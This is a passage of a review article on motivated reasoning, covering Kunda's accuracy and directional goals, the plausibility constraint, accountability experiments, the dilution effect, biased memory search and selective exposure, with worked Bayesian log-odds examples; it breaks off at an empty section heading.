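# Accuracy goals, directional goals and plausibility constraints in motivated reasoning

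## The theory: two kinds of goals and the need for a justification

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a person's wish for a particular conclusion helps determine the conclusion they reach. For example, a first-year student may want to believe that she will do well at university. When a friend asks about her prospects, she thinks of her school prizes before the two exams she failed. She also thinks that she is stubborn and that a long degree rewards stubborn people. She tells her friend that she will probably do well, and she believes it. Nothing she has told herself is false, but with a different wish she could have used facts about her life to argue the opposite.

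Much later research on such cases starts from Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of experiments from across social psychology. Kunda argued that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want to reach, but only as far as they can construct a justification that seems reasonable to them. The argument matters whenever people judge an uncertain question and have a stake in the answer, which can be anything from money to peace of mind. One such question is how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. Direct evidence is sparse, and some people who publish estimates have careers or reputations that depend on the subject.

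Kunda defined a motive as "any wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and divided motives into two kinds. An accuracy goal is the wish to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is. A directional goal is the wish to reach one particular conclusion. Someone with an accuracy goal uses the beliefs and methods that seem most appropriate to the problem, while someone with a directional goal uses those that seem most likely to give the desired answer. An admissions tutor who assesses the student probably has only an accuracy goal. The student may well have both, since she would like to hear good news but also wants to know whether she needs to work harder. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) defend the view that these are two separate goals, each of which can be strong or weak, against the alternative that more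 of one always means less of the other.

### Does a self-serving conclusion need a motive?

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists took the influence of wishes for granted. Molden and Higgins, in *Motivated Thinking*, trace the idea from Freud's work on unconscious drives, through the early social and personality psychologists, to the "New Look" research on perception in the 1940s. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists began to describe the mind as an information processor, and critics reexamined the old experiments.

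The critics mainly targeted the common finding that people who do well on a test tend to credit their ability, while people who do badly tend to blame luck or the test. Miller and Ross in 1975 and Nisbett and Ross in 1980 were among those who pointed out that this pattern can arise without any wish to think well of oneself. A person who has usually done well on tests expects to do well on this one. A good result therefore needs no special explanation, but a bad result is a surprise, and bad luck is a sensible explanation for it. Someone with the same history but no feelings about the result would say the same. The critics held that they could reinterpret every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning in this way. Since each camp could explain any result the other produced, some theorists concluded that experiments on attribution could never settle the matter. The two camps settled into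 what Molden and Higgins call an "uneasy armistice".

Some experiments were harder for the critics to explain. Molden and Higgins describe one by Gollwitzer, Earle and Stephan from 1982. Participants took an intelligence test, pedalled hard on a stationary bicycle while the experimenters scored it, and then waited one, five or nine minutes before learning that they had succeeded or failed. After one minute, their hearts were still racing and they knew the exercise was the reason. After nine minutes, they had calmed down. Both groups showed only a small self-serving pattern. After five minutes, participants were still aroused but no longer connected the feeling with the bicycle, so they took it for a reaction to the result. They strongly credited their ability for success and blamed luck for failure. The delay gave nobody new information about their own intelligence, so expectations alone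 cannot easily explain the difference.

Research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel after acting against their own beliefs, supports the same conclusion. People who freely argue for a position they oppose usually come to agree with it more. Kunda cites an experiment by Cooper, Zanna and Taves in which a tranquilliser eliminated this shift. If people simply inferred their attitudes from what they had just done, as a purely cognitive account holds, the drug should have made no difference. Kunda concluded that it was "no longer tenable" to view all self-serving biases as purely cognitive, but granted that the critics' interpretation still fitted many individual studies.

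Kunda thought the dispute had lasted so long because researchers had neglected the mechanisms. They had shown that people reach flattering conclusions and then argued over whether motive or cognition was the cause, without asking how people reach those conclusions. If a wish works through ordinary mental processes such as recall and inference, choosing between motive and cognition makes little sense, because the wish determines which of those processes people use and what information they apply them to. Several other researchers were moving in this direction. For example, Anderson and Slusher (1986) proposed a two-stage model of how people explain success and failure, in which a motive first influences which background knowledge a person draws on, and the person then picks an explanation from that knowledge.

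### From the wish to the belief

In Kunda's own model, a person who wants something to be true starts by asking whether it is true, such as "Is my date nice?" or, in the student's case, "Will I do well?" People who test an idea tend to look for instances that fit it. Kunda cites an experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people answered general-knowledge questions. Asking them for reasons against their answers lowered their confidence, but asking for reasons in favour left it unchanged, presumably because they had already thought of those reasons unprompted. So a question that suggests one answer tends to bring up evidence for that answer, even when the person has no wish for it to be true.

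Next, the student searches her memory for beliefs and for inferential rules, which are principles for getting from evidence to a conclusion, such as "a large sample is more trustworthy than a small one". She remembers her prizes, which gives her a belief, and she may also adopt the rule that recent results count for more than old ones if her recent results happen to be better. This one-sided retrieval is called biased search. If she does not remember enough, she can combine what she knows into new beliefs. Her theory that a long degree rewards stubborn people is one such belief, and she may not have held it before she needed it.

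She assembles a justification from these materials. According to Kunda, people try to build a case "that would persuade a dispassionate observer", and they draw the desired conclusion only if they can find the evidence to support it. This is the plausibility constraint. If the student had failed every exam for three years, she could not build a case she took seriously from any selection of memories, and she would have to accept that her prospects were poor.

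A classic dissonance experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith shows this constraint. They induced people to tell someone else that a boring task was very enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, these people then rated the task at 1.35 on average, compared with −0.45 for people who had not been induced to praise it. Their ratings were still far less positive than what they had said, although full agreement would have best relieved their discomfort. In another study, people who endorsed a law against free speech became less opposed to it than a comparison group, but they still opposed it. Kunda interprets these results as showing that people changed their attitudes by selectively consulting the ones they already had, which limited how far they could shift.

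This evidence for the search is indirect, as Kunda acknowledged. A person might want both to adopt the new attitude and to keep the old one, and so settle somewhere between them, which would produce the same ratings. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to measure what people retrieve from memory, and by 1990 only a handful of studies had done so.

### The illusion of objectivity

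Throughout, the student feels that she is weighing her prospects fairly. She believes that the evidence alone produced her conclusion, when a wish helped to select it. Kunda called this belief the "illusion of objectivity", a term she took from Pyszczynski and Greenberg. The student does not notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that a different wish would have brought up other memories and rules. She might be able to justify the opposite conclusion on another day. The illusion follows from the plausibility constraint, because someone who has met a real standard of justification can point to real reasons.

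It also makes introspection a poor test of bias. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, describes a related tendency to see others as more susceptible than oneself to many biases, including motivational ones. A person's sincere denial that a stake has affected their judgment is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't.

According to Kunda, motivation causes the bias, while the available beliefs and rules determine its size. Two students with equally strong wishes can deceive themselves to very different degrees if one has a mixed record and the other a uniformly bad one. A strong wish with little to support it may produce less bias than a mild wish with plenty of support, and much of the later research concerns how ambiguous evidence provides that support.

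Kunda left open whether the strength of the wish also matters. In the simplest version of the model, the wish only determines which question a person asks, and the bias comes from ordinary one-sided testing. Someone with a fortune at stake would then be as biased as someone with a passing preference, given the same knowledge. But a strong wish might also lead a person to keep asking questions ("Is the method faulty?", "Is the researcher incompetent?", "Are the results weak?") until one of them gives a usable answer. In that case a larger stake should produce a larger bias, though still within the limits of what the person can justify. The experiments available to Kunda could not distinguish between these versions.

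### Two neighbouring models

In the model that Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, people go through essentially the same sequence of reasoning whatever their goal, and the goal determines where the sequence stops, or "freezes". The student and a jealous classmate would both think first of her prizes, but her wish would make her stop there, while the classmate would carry on to her failed exams. Kunda allowed for early and late stopping but thought different goals could also lead people straight to different beliefs and rules, so the student and the classmate might have no thoughts in common even at the start. In one experiment in Kunda's review, people who had come to see introversion as desirable were more likely to recall an introverted episode first. This supports Kunda's addition, because a model in which goals affect only the stopping point does not predict a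 difference in the first memory.

Kruglanski went on to study a goal that doesn't fit neatly into either of Kunda's definitions. *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996) deals with the need for closure, a desire for definite knowledge on an issue without a preference for any particular answer. People with a strong need for closure seize on an early answer and then freeze on it. They can look like people with a directional goal because they defend their conclusion against new evidence, but they would have defended a different conclusion if they had seen different information first.

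Pyszczynski and Greenberg presented the other model in 1987, in *Toward an Integration of Cognitive and Motivational Perspectives on Social Inference*. They compared how people explain their own successes and failures to hypothesis testing, and proposed that motives can affect any stage: which hypotheses a person thinks of, which rules of inference the person applies, and how the person evaluates the evidence. Kunda regarded this as fully compatible with the 1990 model, but extended it from self-esteem, which was Pyszczynski and Greenberg's concern, to many kinds of wish. Kunda also treated the process as building a justification. A person who needs a justification will invent beliefs to support it, such as the student's theory about stubbornness, and may keep those beliefs after the original question is no longer at issue.

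### Belief and misreporting

Motivated reasoning is different from lying. A company founder who privately gives her product a 20% chance of success but tells investors 60% is lying, because she doesn't believe the number she reports. If her wish to succeed has raised her own estimate to 60%, she is reporting it honestly, even though she sounds the same to investors.

Experiments also have trouble separating sincere belief from self-presentation, because participants may say what makes them look good. Kunda considered whether people who list flattering memories are merely presenting themselves well. But people are also faster to produce memories that fit the trait they have come to want, and differences in reaction time are harder to fake than a list. Biased memory search explains both the change in speed and the change in the number of memories, whereas interference from emotion could explain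 only the speed. This is a reasonable case that some of the effect in the laboratory is real belief. It does not establish that any particular public statement is sincere, and outside the laboratory people can easily exaggerate beliefs that their wishes have already strengthened.

An anonymous survey can in principle help to separate strategic exaggeration from motivated belief, because exaggeration should shrink when nobody can link an answer to the person who gave it, while motivated belief need not. Paying people for correct answers separates the two less clearly, because payment also strengthens the accuracy goal and so may change what people believe.

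### Prior beliefs and log-odds

The critics of the 1970s relied on prior beliefs, meaning what a person thought likely before seeing the evidence in question. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how new evidence should change a belief, makes their argument exact. Its simplest form uses odds. If p is the probability of a claim, the odds are p/(1−p), so that a probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. The rule is then:

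posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

On this scale independent pieces of evidence simply add up, and one can measure a bias by how much it adds.

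Suppose that the student puts her chance of passing the year at 80%, and then fails a practice test. Suppose also that 20% of students who later pass the year fail this test, as do 60% of those who later fail the year. The likelihood ratio is 20/60, or 1/3, so her odds of passing should drop from 4 to 4/3, a probability of 57%. In natural logarithms, her log-odds should fall by 1.10, from 1.39 to 0.29. A flatmate who started at 20% and fails the same test should drop to about 8%, which is also a fall of 1.10 in log-odds. If both update this way, they still disagree widely, but neither is biased.

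Because of her wish, the student decides that the practice test covered the wrong chapters, and she treats the result as if the likelihood ratio were 2/3. Her odds become 8/3, a probability of 73%. The wish has added 0.69 to her log-odds, which makes her odds twice what they would have been without it. An observer who knows only that she failed the test and now says 73% cannot detect this, because a student who started at 89% (odds of 8 to 1) and took the result at face value would also arrive at 73%.

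Even an observer who saw her dismiss the test could not be sure that her reasoning was motivated. A person with good grounds for confidence has some reason to suspect a test that contradicts them, and some philosophers and psychologists regard this extra suspicion as perfectly rational. Hutmacher and colleagues reply that whether it is rational depends on where the confidence came from. If people have chosen their sources to support what they want to believe, their prior beliefs are already biased, and applying Bayes' rule correctly will preserve that bias.

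### What researchers have settled since 1990

Hutmacher and colleagues regard the basic effect as very robust, noting that researchers have replicated it "over and over again" with different topics, designs and measures. They are much less satisfied with the explanation for it, and list three open questions.

One open question is what triggers motivated reasoning. Many researchers think a conclusion must touch a person's identity or self-image. If so, a coffee drinker who doubts a study on the harms of caffeine is protecting her self-image as a coffee drinker more than the pleasure of her next cup. Yet something similar appears in abstract learning tasks that have nothing to do with the self, and nobody knows whether the same mechanism is responsible. The answer matters for judging stakes, since the motives created by money and identity may differ in direction and strength.

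Researchers also disagree about the processes involved. Kunda thought memory search was central, but later research has found only a small and inconsistent tendency to remember welcome information better. The clearest evidence is for how people evaluate information presented to them. Some researchers agree with Kunda that people apply different arguments and rules to welcome and unwelcome information. Others hold that people only think harder about unwelcome information, which is called selective scrutiny. Hutmacher and colleagues note that both can be true.

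The last question, which dates from the 1970s, is whether biased-looking judgments come from what people want to be true or from what they already believe. The two often coincide, so the same judgment can come from either. Successfully repeating an ambiguous experiment does not make it less ambiguous. Hutmacher and colleagues think that wishes and prior beliefs probably both contribute, and they call for experiments that measure the two separately. They also raise a problem that better experiments may not solve. Calling a judgment biased requires knowing what an unbiased judgment would have been, and when a participant rates the strength of a study on a scale, there is usually no correct rating to compare it with.

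## Having to justify a judgment: what the wish to be accurate changes

In some tasks, researchers can detect a bias without knowing the right answer. For example, the order in which people read two equally relevant facts about a stranger should not affect their opinion of the stranger. If people who read the flattering fact first form a better opinion than people who read it last, the order has biased at least some of them. In the 1980s, several psychologists used tasks like this, in which participants had no reason to prefer either answer, to study accuracy goals separately from directional goals. They made some participants care more about being right, usually by telling them that they would have to justify their judgments to someone else. Psychologists call this pressure accountability.

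### First impressions, anchors and essays

In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) suspected that people under time pressure settle on an early idea and stop noticing alternatives, while people who fear a mistake keep looking. They ran three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. Some participants had to hurry, and some expected others to evaluate their judgments.

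One experiment examined the primacy effect, the tendency to give too much weight to what we learn first about a person. According to Kruglanski's later account in *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness*, time pressure made this effect larger and accountability made it smaller. Kunda adds that participants who wanted to be accurate relied less on ethnic stereotypes when they judged the quality of essays.

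Another experiment tested anchoring, in which people start from an available number and adjust it too little. Participants compared the chances of simple and compound events. If a plan has seven independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%, but a person who anchors on 90% will give a much higher figure. People make the opposite error when only one of several things has to happen. If seven independent parts of a machine each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 52%, but a person who starts from 10% will probably guess too low. Time pressure generally increased both errors, and accountability reduced them. These probabilities can be calculated exactly, so it is clear that the accountable participants were closer to the truth.

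Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen confirmed the results on first impressions in three more experiments, published in 1985 as *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*. In two of these, they made participants more afraid of error by increasing the harm a mistake would do to the person being judged.

In a 1983 study using a simulated murder trial, Philip Tetlock found that participants usually gave more weight to the evidence they read first. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) reports that when participants expected to justify their views, this primacy effect disappeared and they remembered more of the evidence.

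People tend to attribute an action to someone's character or attitudes and to underrate the pressure of the situation. Tetlock studied this tendency in 1985. In Molden and Higgins's description of the study, participants read an essay for or against affirmative action and learned that an experimenter had told the author which side to take. Participants without any special motivation still took the essay as a sign of the author's own opinion. Those who expected to discuss their impressions with the experimenter judged the author to be neutral, whichever essay they had read.

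### Careful thought or mere caution?

Another possible explanation for these results is that people who expect to defend a judgment move towards the middle of the scale, where fewer critics can object. Biased judgments are often too extreme, so this caution alone would make people look less biased.

In the 1985 experiment, Tetlock tested whether accountable participants were thinking more carefully or just being cautious by varying how much choice the essay's author had over which side to argue. Merely cautious participants would have moderated their judgments of the author's opinion even when the author chose freely, although a strongly worded essay is then good evidence of a strong opinion. The accountable participants moderated their judgments only when the author had little choice. Kunda took this as evidence of more careful thought, but granted that caution might explain some of the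 other findings.

The timing of the instruction also counts against the explanation that participants merely wanted to look careful. In both of Tetlock's experiments, accountability reduced the bias only if participants learned of it before they saw the evidence. Learning of it afterward had no effect, even though they had not yet given their judgments and could still have made themselves look careful. Kunda concluded that an accuracy goal works by changing how people take in information. A person who has read the evidence carelessly has already interpreted it, and a later wish to be accurate does not seem to undo that interpretation.

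Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, found the same pattern in a task with correct answers. They showed participants how people had answered 16 items of a personality test and asked them to predict those people's answers to further items. Participants who knew in advance that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate and less overconfident. Telling them afterwards did not help. The accountable participants also wrote more complex descriptions of the test-takers, with more alternatives and more connections between traits, which is more direct evidence of careful thought than a change in the final judgment.

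### The dilution effect

More complex thinking helps people who would otherwise overlook something important, but Tetlock and Boettger suspected that it would do harm when only one or two facts matter and the rest are distractions.

In one experiment, 160 undergraduates predicted the grade average of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours he studied each week, either 31 or 3. Others also learned, for example, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and that his friends thought him honest. In a pretest, at least 80% of raters had judged each of these details useless for predicting grades. A useless detail is equally likely whether Robert's grades are good or bad, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds nothing to the log-odds. The extra details should therefore not have changed the predictions.

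Half of the participants expected a taped interview about their impressions, while the experimenters promised the other half confidentiality. The table shows the average distance between the participants' predictions and 3.0, roughly the average grade at the university.

| What participants knew | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hours and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
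| Hours and facts that pointed the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Hours and facts that pointed the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Irrelevant details pulled both groups' predictions towards the average, a pattern known as the dilution effect. The unaccountable participants' predictions moved a little under half of the way to the average, while the accountable participants' moved more than four fifths of the way. The same happened when participants judged how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser. Caution cannot explain the difference, because the accountable participants' predictions were as extreme as the unaccountable participants' when they knew only the hours of study, and more extreme when they had extra facts pointing the same way.

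The participants' notes suggest that they went wrong by working hard to find a use for irrelevant information. One accountable participant took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial and would get worse grades. Another inferred from his occasional sport that he had a lot of energy and would get better ones.

Tetlock and Boettger raised an objection to calling this an error. People seldom mention irrelevant facts in ordinary conversation, so participants could reasonably assume that the experimenter had included the details for a reason. The instructions had told them that they might not find the information useful, which weakens the objection but does not remove it, because the experimenter still chose to include the details. The objection is weaker outside the laboratory, where irrelevant information often reaches people without anyone having chosen it for them.

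### Telling people to be unbiased

Lord, Lepper and Preston reported another failure in 1984, this time with people who already held strong opinions. They repeated a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty evaluated research on whether it deters murder, and each side gave higher ratings to research that supported its view. Participants who were asked to be as objective and unbiased as possible were just as biased as those who received no such request. The bias disappeared in another group, whose members had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

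The request to be unbiased probably failed because of the illusion of objectivity, in which people already believe they are being fair and so have no reason to do anything differently when asked to be fair. The other instruction gave them something specific to do. A supporter of the death penalty who has just praised the method of a favourable study has to imagine the same method producing an unfavourable result, and may then notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. This fits the finding of Koriat and colleagues that people become less confident in an answer when they have to list reasons against it.

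### When an accuracy goal helps

Kunda concluded from such successes and failures that an accuracy goal reduces bias only if people have a better strategy than the one they would otherwise use, recognise that it is better, and can recall it when they need it.

The accountable participants in the murder trial met all three conditions. They knew how to weigh the later evidence as carefully as the earlier evidence, they would have agreed that this was the right way to judge a defendant, and they could do it once they had a reason to make the effort. But a person who has never learned that small samples are unreliable cannot take this into account, however much they want to be right. Kunda gives a similar explanation for why incentives do little to reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it.

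Participants in the dilution experiment could have ignored the tennis, but they failed to recognise that this was the better strategy because using all of the information seemed more thorough. Participants in the death-penalty experiment seem to have lacked only the ability to call up the right strategy unprompted. They could imagine an opposite result, but most did not think to do so until the experimenters told them to.

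Molden and Higgins cite experiments in which accuracy goals lost their effect when participants were in a hurry or had few mental resources. They also note that people cannot correct a bias they are unaware of. This may be why accountability did so little in a study by Russo and colleagues, described in INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000). Auditors and salespeople distorted new information in favour of whichever option was already ahead. Accountability reduced the distortion only among the salespeople, and only to a limited extent.

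### Justifying a judgment to a known audience

In the early experiments, participants also did not know what their audience thought, which turned out to be important. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some expected to justify their opinions to a liberal, some to a conservative, and some to a person whose views they did not know. Others expected to remain anonymous. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before stating their opinions, and others afterwards.

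People who knew the audience's views moved their stated opinions towards those views. People who did not know them, and had not yet taken a position, thought in more complex and self-critical ways, as though preparing for objections from any side. People who had already committed themselves spent most of their effort defending what they had said, which can do harm. In an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw, decision makers with little job security who had to answer to a sceptical board were the most likely to put more resources into a failing policy.

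A demand for justification can create either an accuracy goal or a directional one. Participants may have shifted towards a known audience's views partly out of tact, since they expected to meet the other person. But someone who has to defend an opinion to colleagues whose views they know, or who has already published it, has a reason to look for arguments on one side.

### Paying people to judge political news

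In most of these experiments, participants had no preferred answer. Many people do have one on political questions, and Kunda suspected that an accuracy goal could then even make the bias worse. Four experiments published in 2023, with 3,364 American participants, tested the effect of paying people for judging political news correctly.

In the first experiment, 462 people judged whether each of 16 headlines was accurate. Half of the headlines were true, and half appealed more to Democrats than to Republicans. Some participants could earn up to a dollar for correct answers. The researchers measured partisan bias by counting the headlines each person believed that favoured their own party and subtracting those they believed that favoured the other party. This difference averaged 1.91 without payment and 1.31 with it, a reduction of 31%, or 0.28 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Paid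 participants also got slightly more answers right, 11.01 out of 16 compared with 10.43.

Almost all of the improvement came from true headlines that favoured the other party. Participants believed 38% of these without payment and 52% with it. Across all four experiments, this effect was 0.47 standard deviations. Payment did not make people noticeably more sceptical of false headlines that favoured their own side.

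The second experiment also paid some people to identify articles that members of their own party would like. This made them worse at telling true headlines from false ones. People who could earn money for both tasks did worse than people who could earn it only for accuracy. A known audience has a similar effect, but these participants only had to think about what their allies would like, without having to face them.

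Paid participants may have been guessing what fact-checkers would say without changing their own minds. To test this, the fourth experiment gave some participants a short text about how much people value accuracy and a promise of feedback instead of money. Their belief in true headlines that favoured the other party rose from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% for people who received money. This makes it less likely that guessing explains the whole effect, but does not rule it out, because the text did not significantly reduce partisan bias or improve overall accuracy. About 70% of the bias also remained when participants were paid. Prior beliefs may account for this remaining bias, or a dollar may have been too little to outweigh party loyalty.

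A later experiment appealed to conservatives' political identity to strengthen their accuracy goal. Participants reported valuing accuracy more, but their judgments of true and false headlines did not improve significantly. Either the change in what they valued was too small to affect their judgments, or they had no better way to judge the headlines.

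## Remembering oneself as outgoing: biased search of memory

Supporters of rival parties differ in both what they believe and what they want, so it is hard to say why they judge the same headline differently. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen people a new desire. The people given the desire and those not given it start with the same beliefs on average, so a difference in what they later remember probably comes from something the experimenter did.

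### The extraversion experiments

In 1989, Kunda and Sanitioso had some students read that extraversion, a tendency to be outgoing, helps people succeed academically. Other students read the same about introversion, a tendency to be quiet and reserved. The students tried to explain the finding and then rated their own personalities in what seemed to be an unrelated task. Each group rated itself higher on the trait it had read about than the other group did, presumably because students want to have traits that bring success.

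In 1990, Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong studied the memories behind this shift. They again led students to want to be introverted or extraverted, then asked them for episodes from their own lives that showed how outgoing or shy they were. Kunda reports that students who wanted to be introverted tended to recall an introverted episode first and recalled more such episodes overall. When the researchers timed recall in another study, students who wanted to be introverted produced introverted memories faster, and extraverted ones more slowly, than those who wanted to be extraverted.

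Kaufmann, Sojo and colleagues describe a later experiment of the same kind, with 127 psychology students, in *Implicit and explicit Motivated Self-Perception as hypothesis-driven self-construal*. Each student read a 98-word summary of an invented study linking one of the two traits to success at work. The table shows the averages for each group and, in the last column, the difference in standard deviations.

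| Measure | Read that introversion helps | Read that extraversion helps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of introversion for professional success (1–10) | 6.67 | 5.08 | 0.66 |
| Share of recalled episodes that were introverted | 39% | 24% | 0.50 |
| Own introversion (1–10) | 5.31 | 4.68 | 0.32 |

The difference in memories is medium-sized and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The difference in self-ratings is less certain (p = 0.07), perhaps because the students rated themselves on only one item. The study also lacked a control group that read neither summary, so the results cannot show whether one summary or both affected the students.

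Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong tested whether students' self-ratings in the main experiments changed simply because reading about a trait had put it on their minds. They told some students that a trait helps people succeed as police officers, a career few of them wanted. These students agreed that the trait was desirable, but their self-ratings did not change. This also makes it less likely that students in the main experiments were just claiming a trait to impress the researchers.

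An earlier experiment by Markus and Kunda supports the same conclusion. They made people feel either extremely unusual or extremely ordinary, and participants found both feelings unpleasant. Participants were then relatively quick to agree that words for the opposite quality described them. If they had simply remembered whatever was on their minds, those who felt unusual should have been quicker to agree with words for being unusual.

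### How far the wish could move people

Most of the students in the 1989 experiment considered themselves extraverts. Students who read that introversion brings success rated themselves as less extraverted than the others did, but still as extraverted. The 1990 study tested this limit directly by selecting known extraverts and introverts. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted when they had reason to want to be extraverted, but in every condition the extraverts rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did.

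The plausibility constraint predicts that an extravert who wants to be introverted can remember some quiet evenings at home, but will also remember going to parties. Consistent with this, in the experiment by Kaufmann and colleagues, even students who had read material favouring introversion recalled outgoing behaviour in about 61% of their episodes.

The shifts can be very small. Dunning, Story and Tan (1989) gave people a training session that praised either social skills or task skills as the way to succeed in business. Participants raised their self-ratings on the praised skills and lowered them on the others, but the largest average change was 4.3 points on a 100-point scale. Participants had held these wishes for only minutes, and people know a great deal about their own personalities. A wish held for years could have a larger effect, but experiments this short cannot measure that.

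It is also hard to show that the memories cause the change in self-image. A person could first decide that she is introverted and then recall episodes to match, and the students in the later experiment did rate themselves before they recalled anything. Among those who had read material favouring introversion, the ones who recalled a larger share of introverted episodes also rated themselves as more introverted (a correlation of 0.54), but real introverts would show the same pattern even if they had no wish to see themselves that way.

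Studies of health habits are similarly open to more than one explanation. Ross, McFarland and Fletcher found in 1981 that people who had come to believe that brushing their teeth was unhealthy reported having brushed less often recently than people who had come to believe it was healthy. The first group may have searched their memories for reassuring evidence, or they may have reasoned that they could not have brushed often because they disliked it, without noticing that the dislike was new. Kunda considered this second explanation plausible for the toothbrushing study, but less so for a similar study on caffeine, in which the researchers did not try to hide the change in attitude from participants.

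### How a question can bias a search

The simplest version of Kunda's model can explain all these results, because a student who asks herself "Am I extraverted?" will look for times when she was. Psychologists call this a positive test strategy.

People search their memories selectively even when they have nothing to gain from the answer. In 1979, Snyder and Cantor had participants read about a woman called Jane, who was outgoing on some occasions and shy on others. Two days later, some considered whether she would suit a job selling property, and others a job as a research librarian. Both groups mostly recalled facts that fitted the job they were considering, and judged her better suited to that job than to the other. Kunda cited this study together with Sanitioso's 1989 dissertation.

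In 1993, Kunda, Fong, Sanitioso and Reber showed that a question can lead people even towards an answer they would not want. They asked some people whether they were happy with their social lives and others whether they were unhappy. Those asked whether they were unhappy then described themselves as less happy than the others did.

A positive test strategy is often sensible. To find out whether a stranger is an extravert, one can reasonably ask whether he enjoys parties, since he may say no. The strategy misleads people when they have examples of both extraverted and introverted behavior and forget that they looked for only one kind.

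Suppose that extraverts are outgoing on 70% of social occasions and introverts on 30%. If a woman thinks of five occasions at random and was outgoing on all of them, the likelihood ratio in favour of her being an extravert is (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69. This adds 4.2 to the log-odds and turns even odds into a probability of almost 99%. But if she searched for outgoing occasions and stopped after finding five, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, because nearly any introvert could find five as well. Her memories are then almost no evidence of which type she is, even though they are accurate. The shifts in the experiments were far smaller than a move from even odds to 99%, so in practice people discount such memories heavily or weigh them against what they already know.

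Kunda left open whether a wish does more than lead people to ask a particular question, and the comparison with police officers does not settle this. It shows that thinking about a trait is not enough to change people's self-image, but students who do not want to join the police also have no reason to ask themselves whether they have the trait. A better test would give everyone the same question and vary only how much they want a particular answer. If a wish only leads people to ask the question, the bias should disappear when they ask the opposite question with equal care. The death-penalty experiment in which participants imagined the opposite result fits this prediction, although it tested how people evaluate research, not what they remember.

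### Memory for arguments on both sides

If wishes generally bias memory, people should also remember new information better when it supports their views. Eagly, Chen, Chaiken and Shaw-Barnes statistically combined the studies of this question in a 1999 meta-analysis. Hutmacher and colleagues rely mainly on this meta-analysis when they describe the effect as small and inconsistent.

Eagly and colleagues then ran experiments to find out why the effect was so inconsistent. They concluded in *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?* (2001) that people can defend an attitude without avoiding the arguments against it. Participants often paid attention to opposing information, examined it carefully and remembered it fairly well. For example, they disapproved of messages about abortion that they disagreed with, but remembered them as well as the ones they agreed with.

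These results weaken the claim that people generally forget what they don't want to hear, but they are less of a problem for the extraversion experiments. A person who reads an argument against her views has a reason to oppose it, and working out a reply will probably help her remember it. The students in the extraversion experiments had no argument to answer. They had also formed their memories long before they learned that either trait was useful, so wanting to have that trait could affect only which memories they retrieved. Biased search may therefore be stronger when people search a large, mixed set of memories than when they try to recall an argument they have just read.

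### Choosing what to read

People can also search selectively outside their own memories. In a 1961 study by Adams, mothers said whether they thought heredity or environment mattered more in child development, then chose between speeches defending each view. Most chose the speech that agreed with them. Psychologists call this preference selective exposure.

Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined 91 such studies with just under 8,000 participants. On average, people preferred agreeable information by 0.36 standard deviations. Where studies recorded choices, the researchers had converted the odds to this measure by taking their logarithm and dividing by 1.81. Reversing the calculation gives e^(0.36 × 1.81), or about 1.92. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* gives the same figure, and interprets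 it to mean that people sought 1.92 supporting items for every opposing one. On that reading, people clearly preferred supporting information, but about a third of the items they chose were opposing ones.

People's preference for agreeable information was stronger when they were committed to a view, when the view related to their values and when someone had just challenged it. It was weaker when they felt confident. Personal stakes seem to matter in some of the studies. Smokers have more to lose than non-smokers if the evidence against smoking is good, and in four experiments by Brock and Balloun (1967), their preference for agreeable information ranged from 0.74 to 1.21, compared with −0.06 to 0.42 for non-smokers. However, Feather (1963) found almost no preference in either group.

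The meta-analysis does not test Kunda's account of question framing. Hart and colleagues excluded studies in which people choose questions to test an idea, because a question can always produce an unwelcome answer. In the studies they included, participants usually saw titles or summaries and knew which side each article supported. Outside the laboratory, people may also encounter mostly agreeable information without choosing it, such as when their friends and colleagues share their views.

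Later studies have found selective exposure in online media and among experts, including clinical psychologists making diagnoses. Hutmacher and colleagues cite Vedejová and Čavojová (2022) as evidence that people prefer agreeable information when they search online, and that selective memory is often not prominent. This matches the two meta-analyses, in which the preference was moderate for choosing information and small for remembering it.

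### Reading the other side in order to answer it

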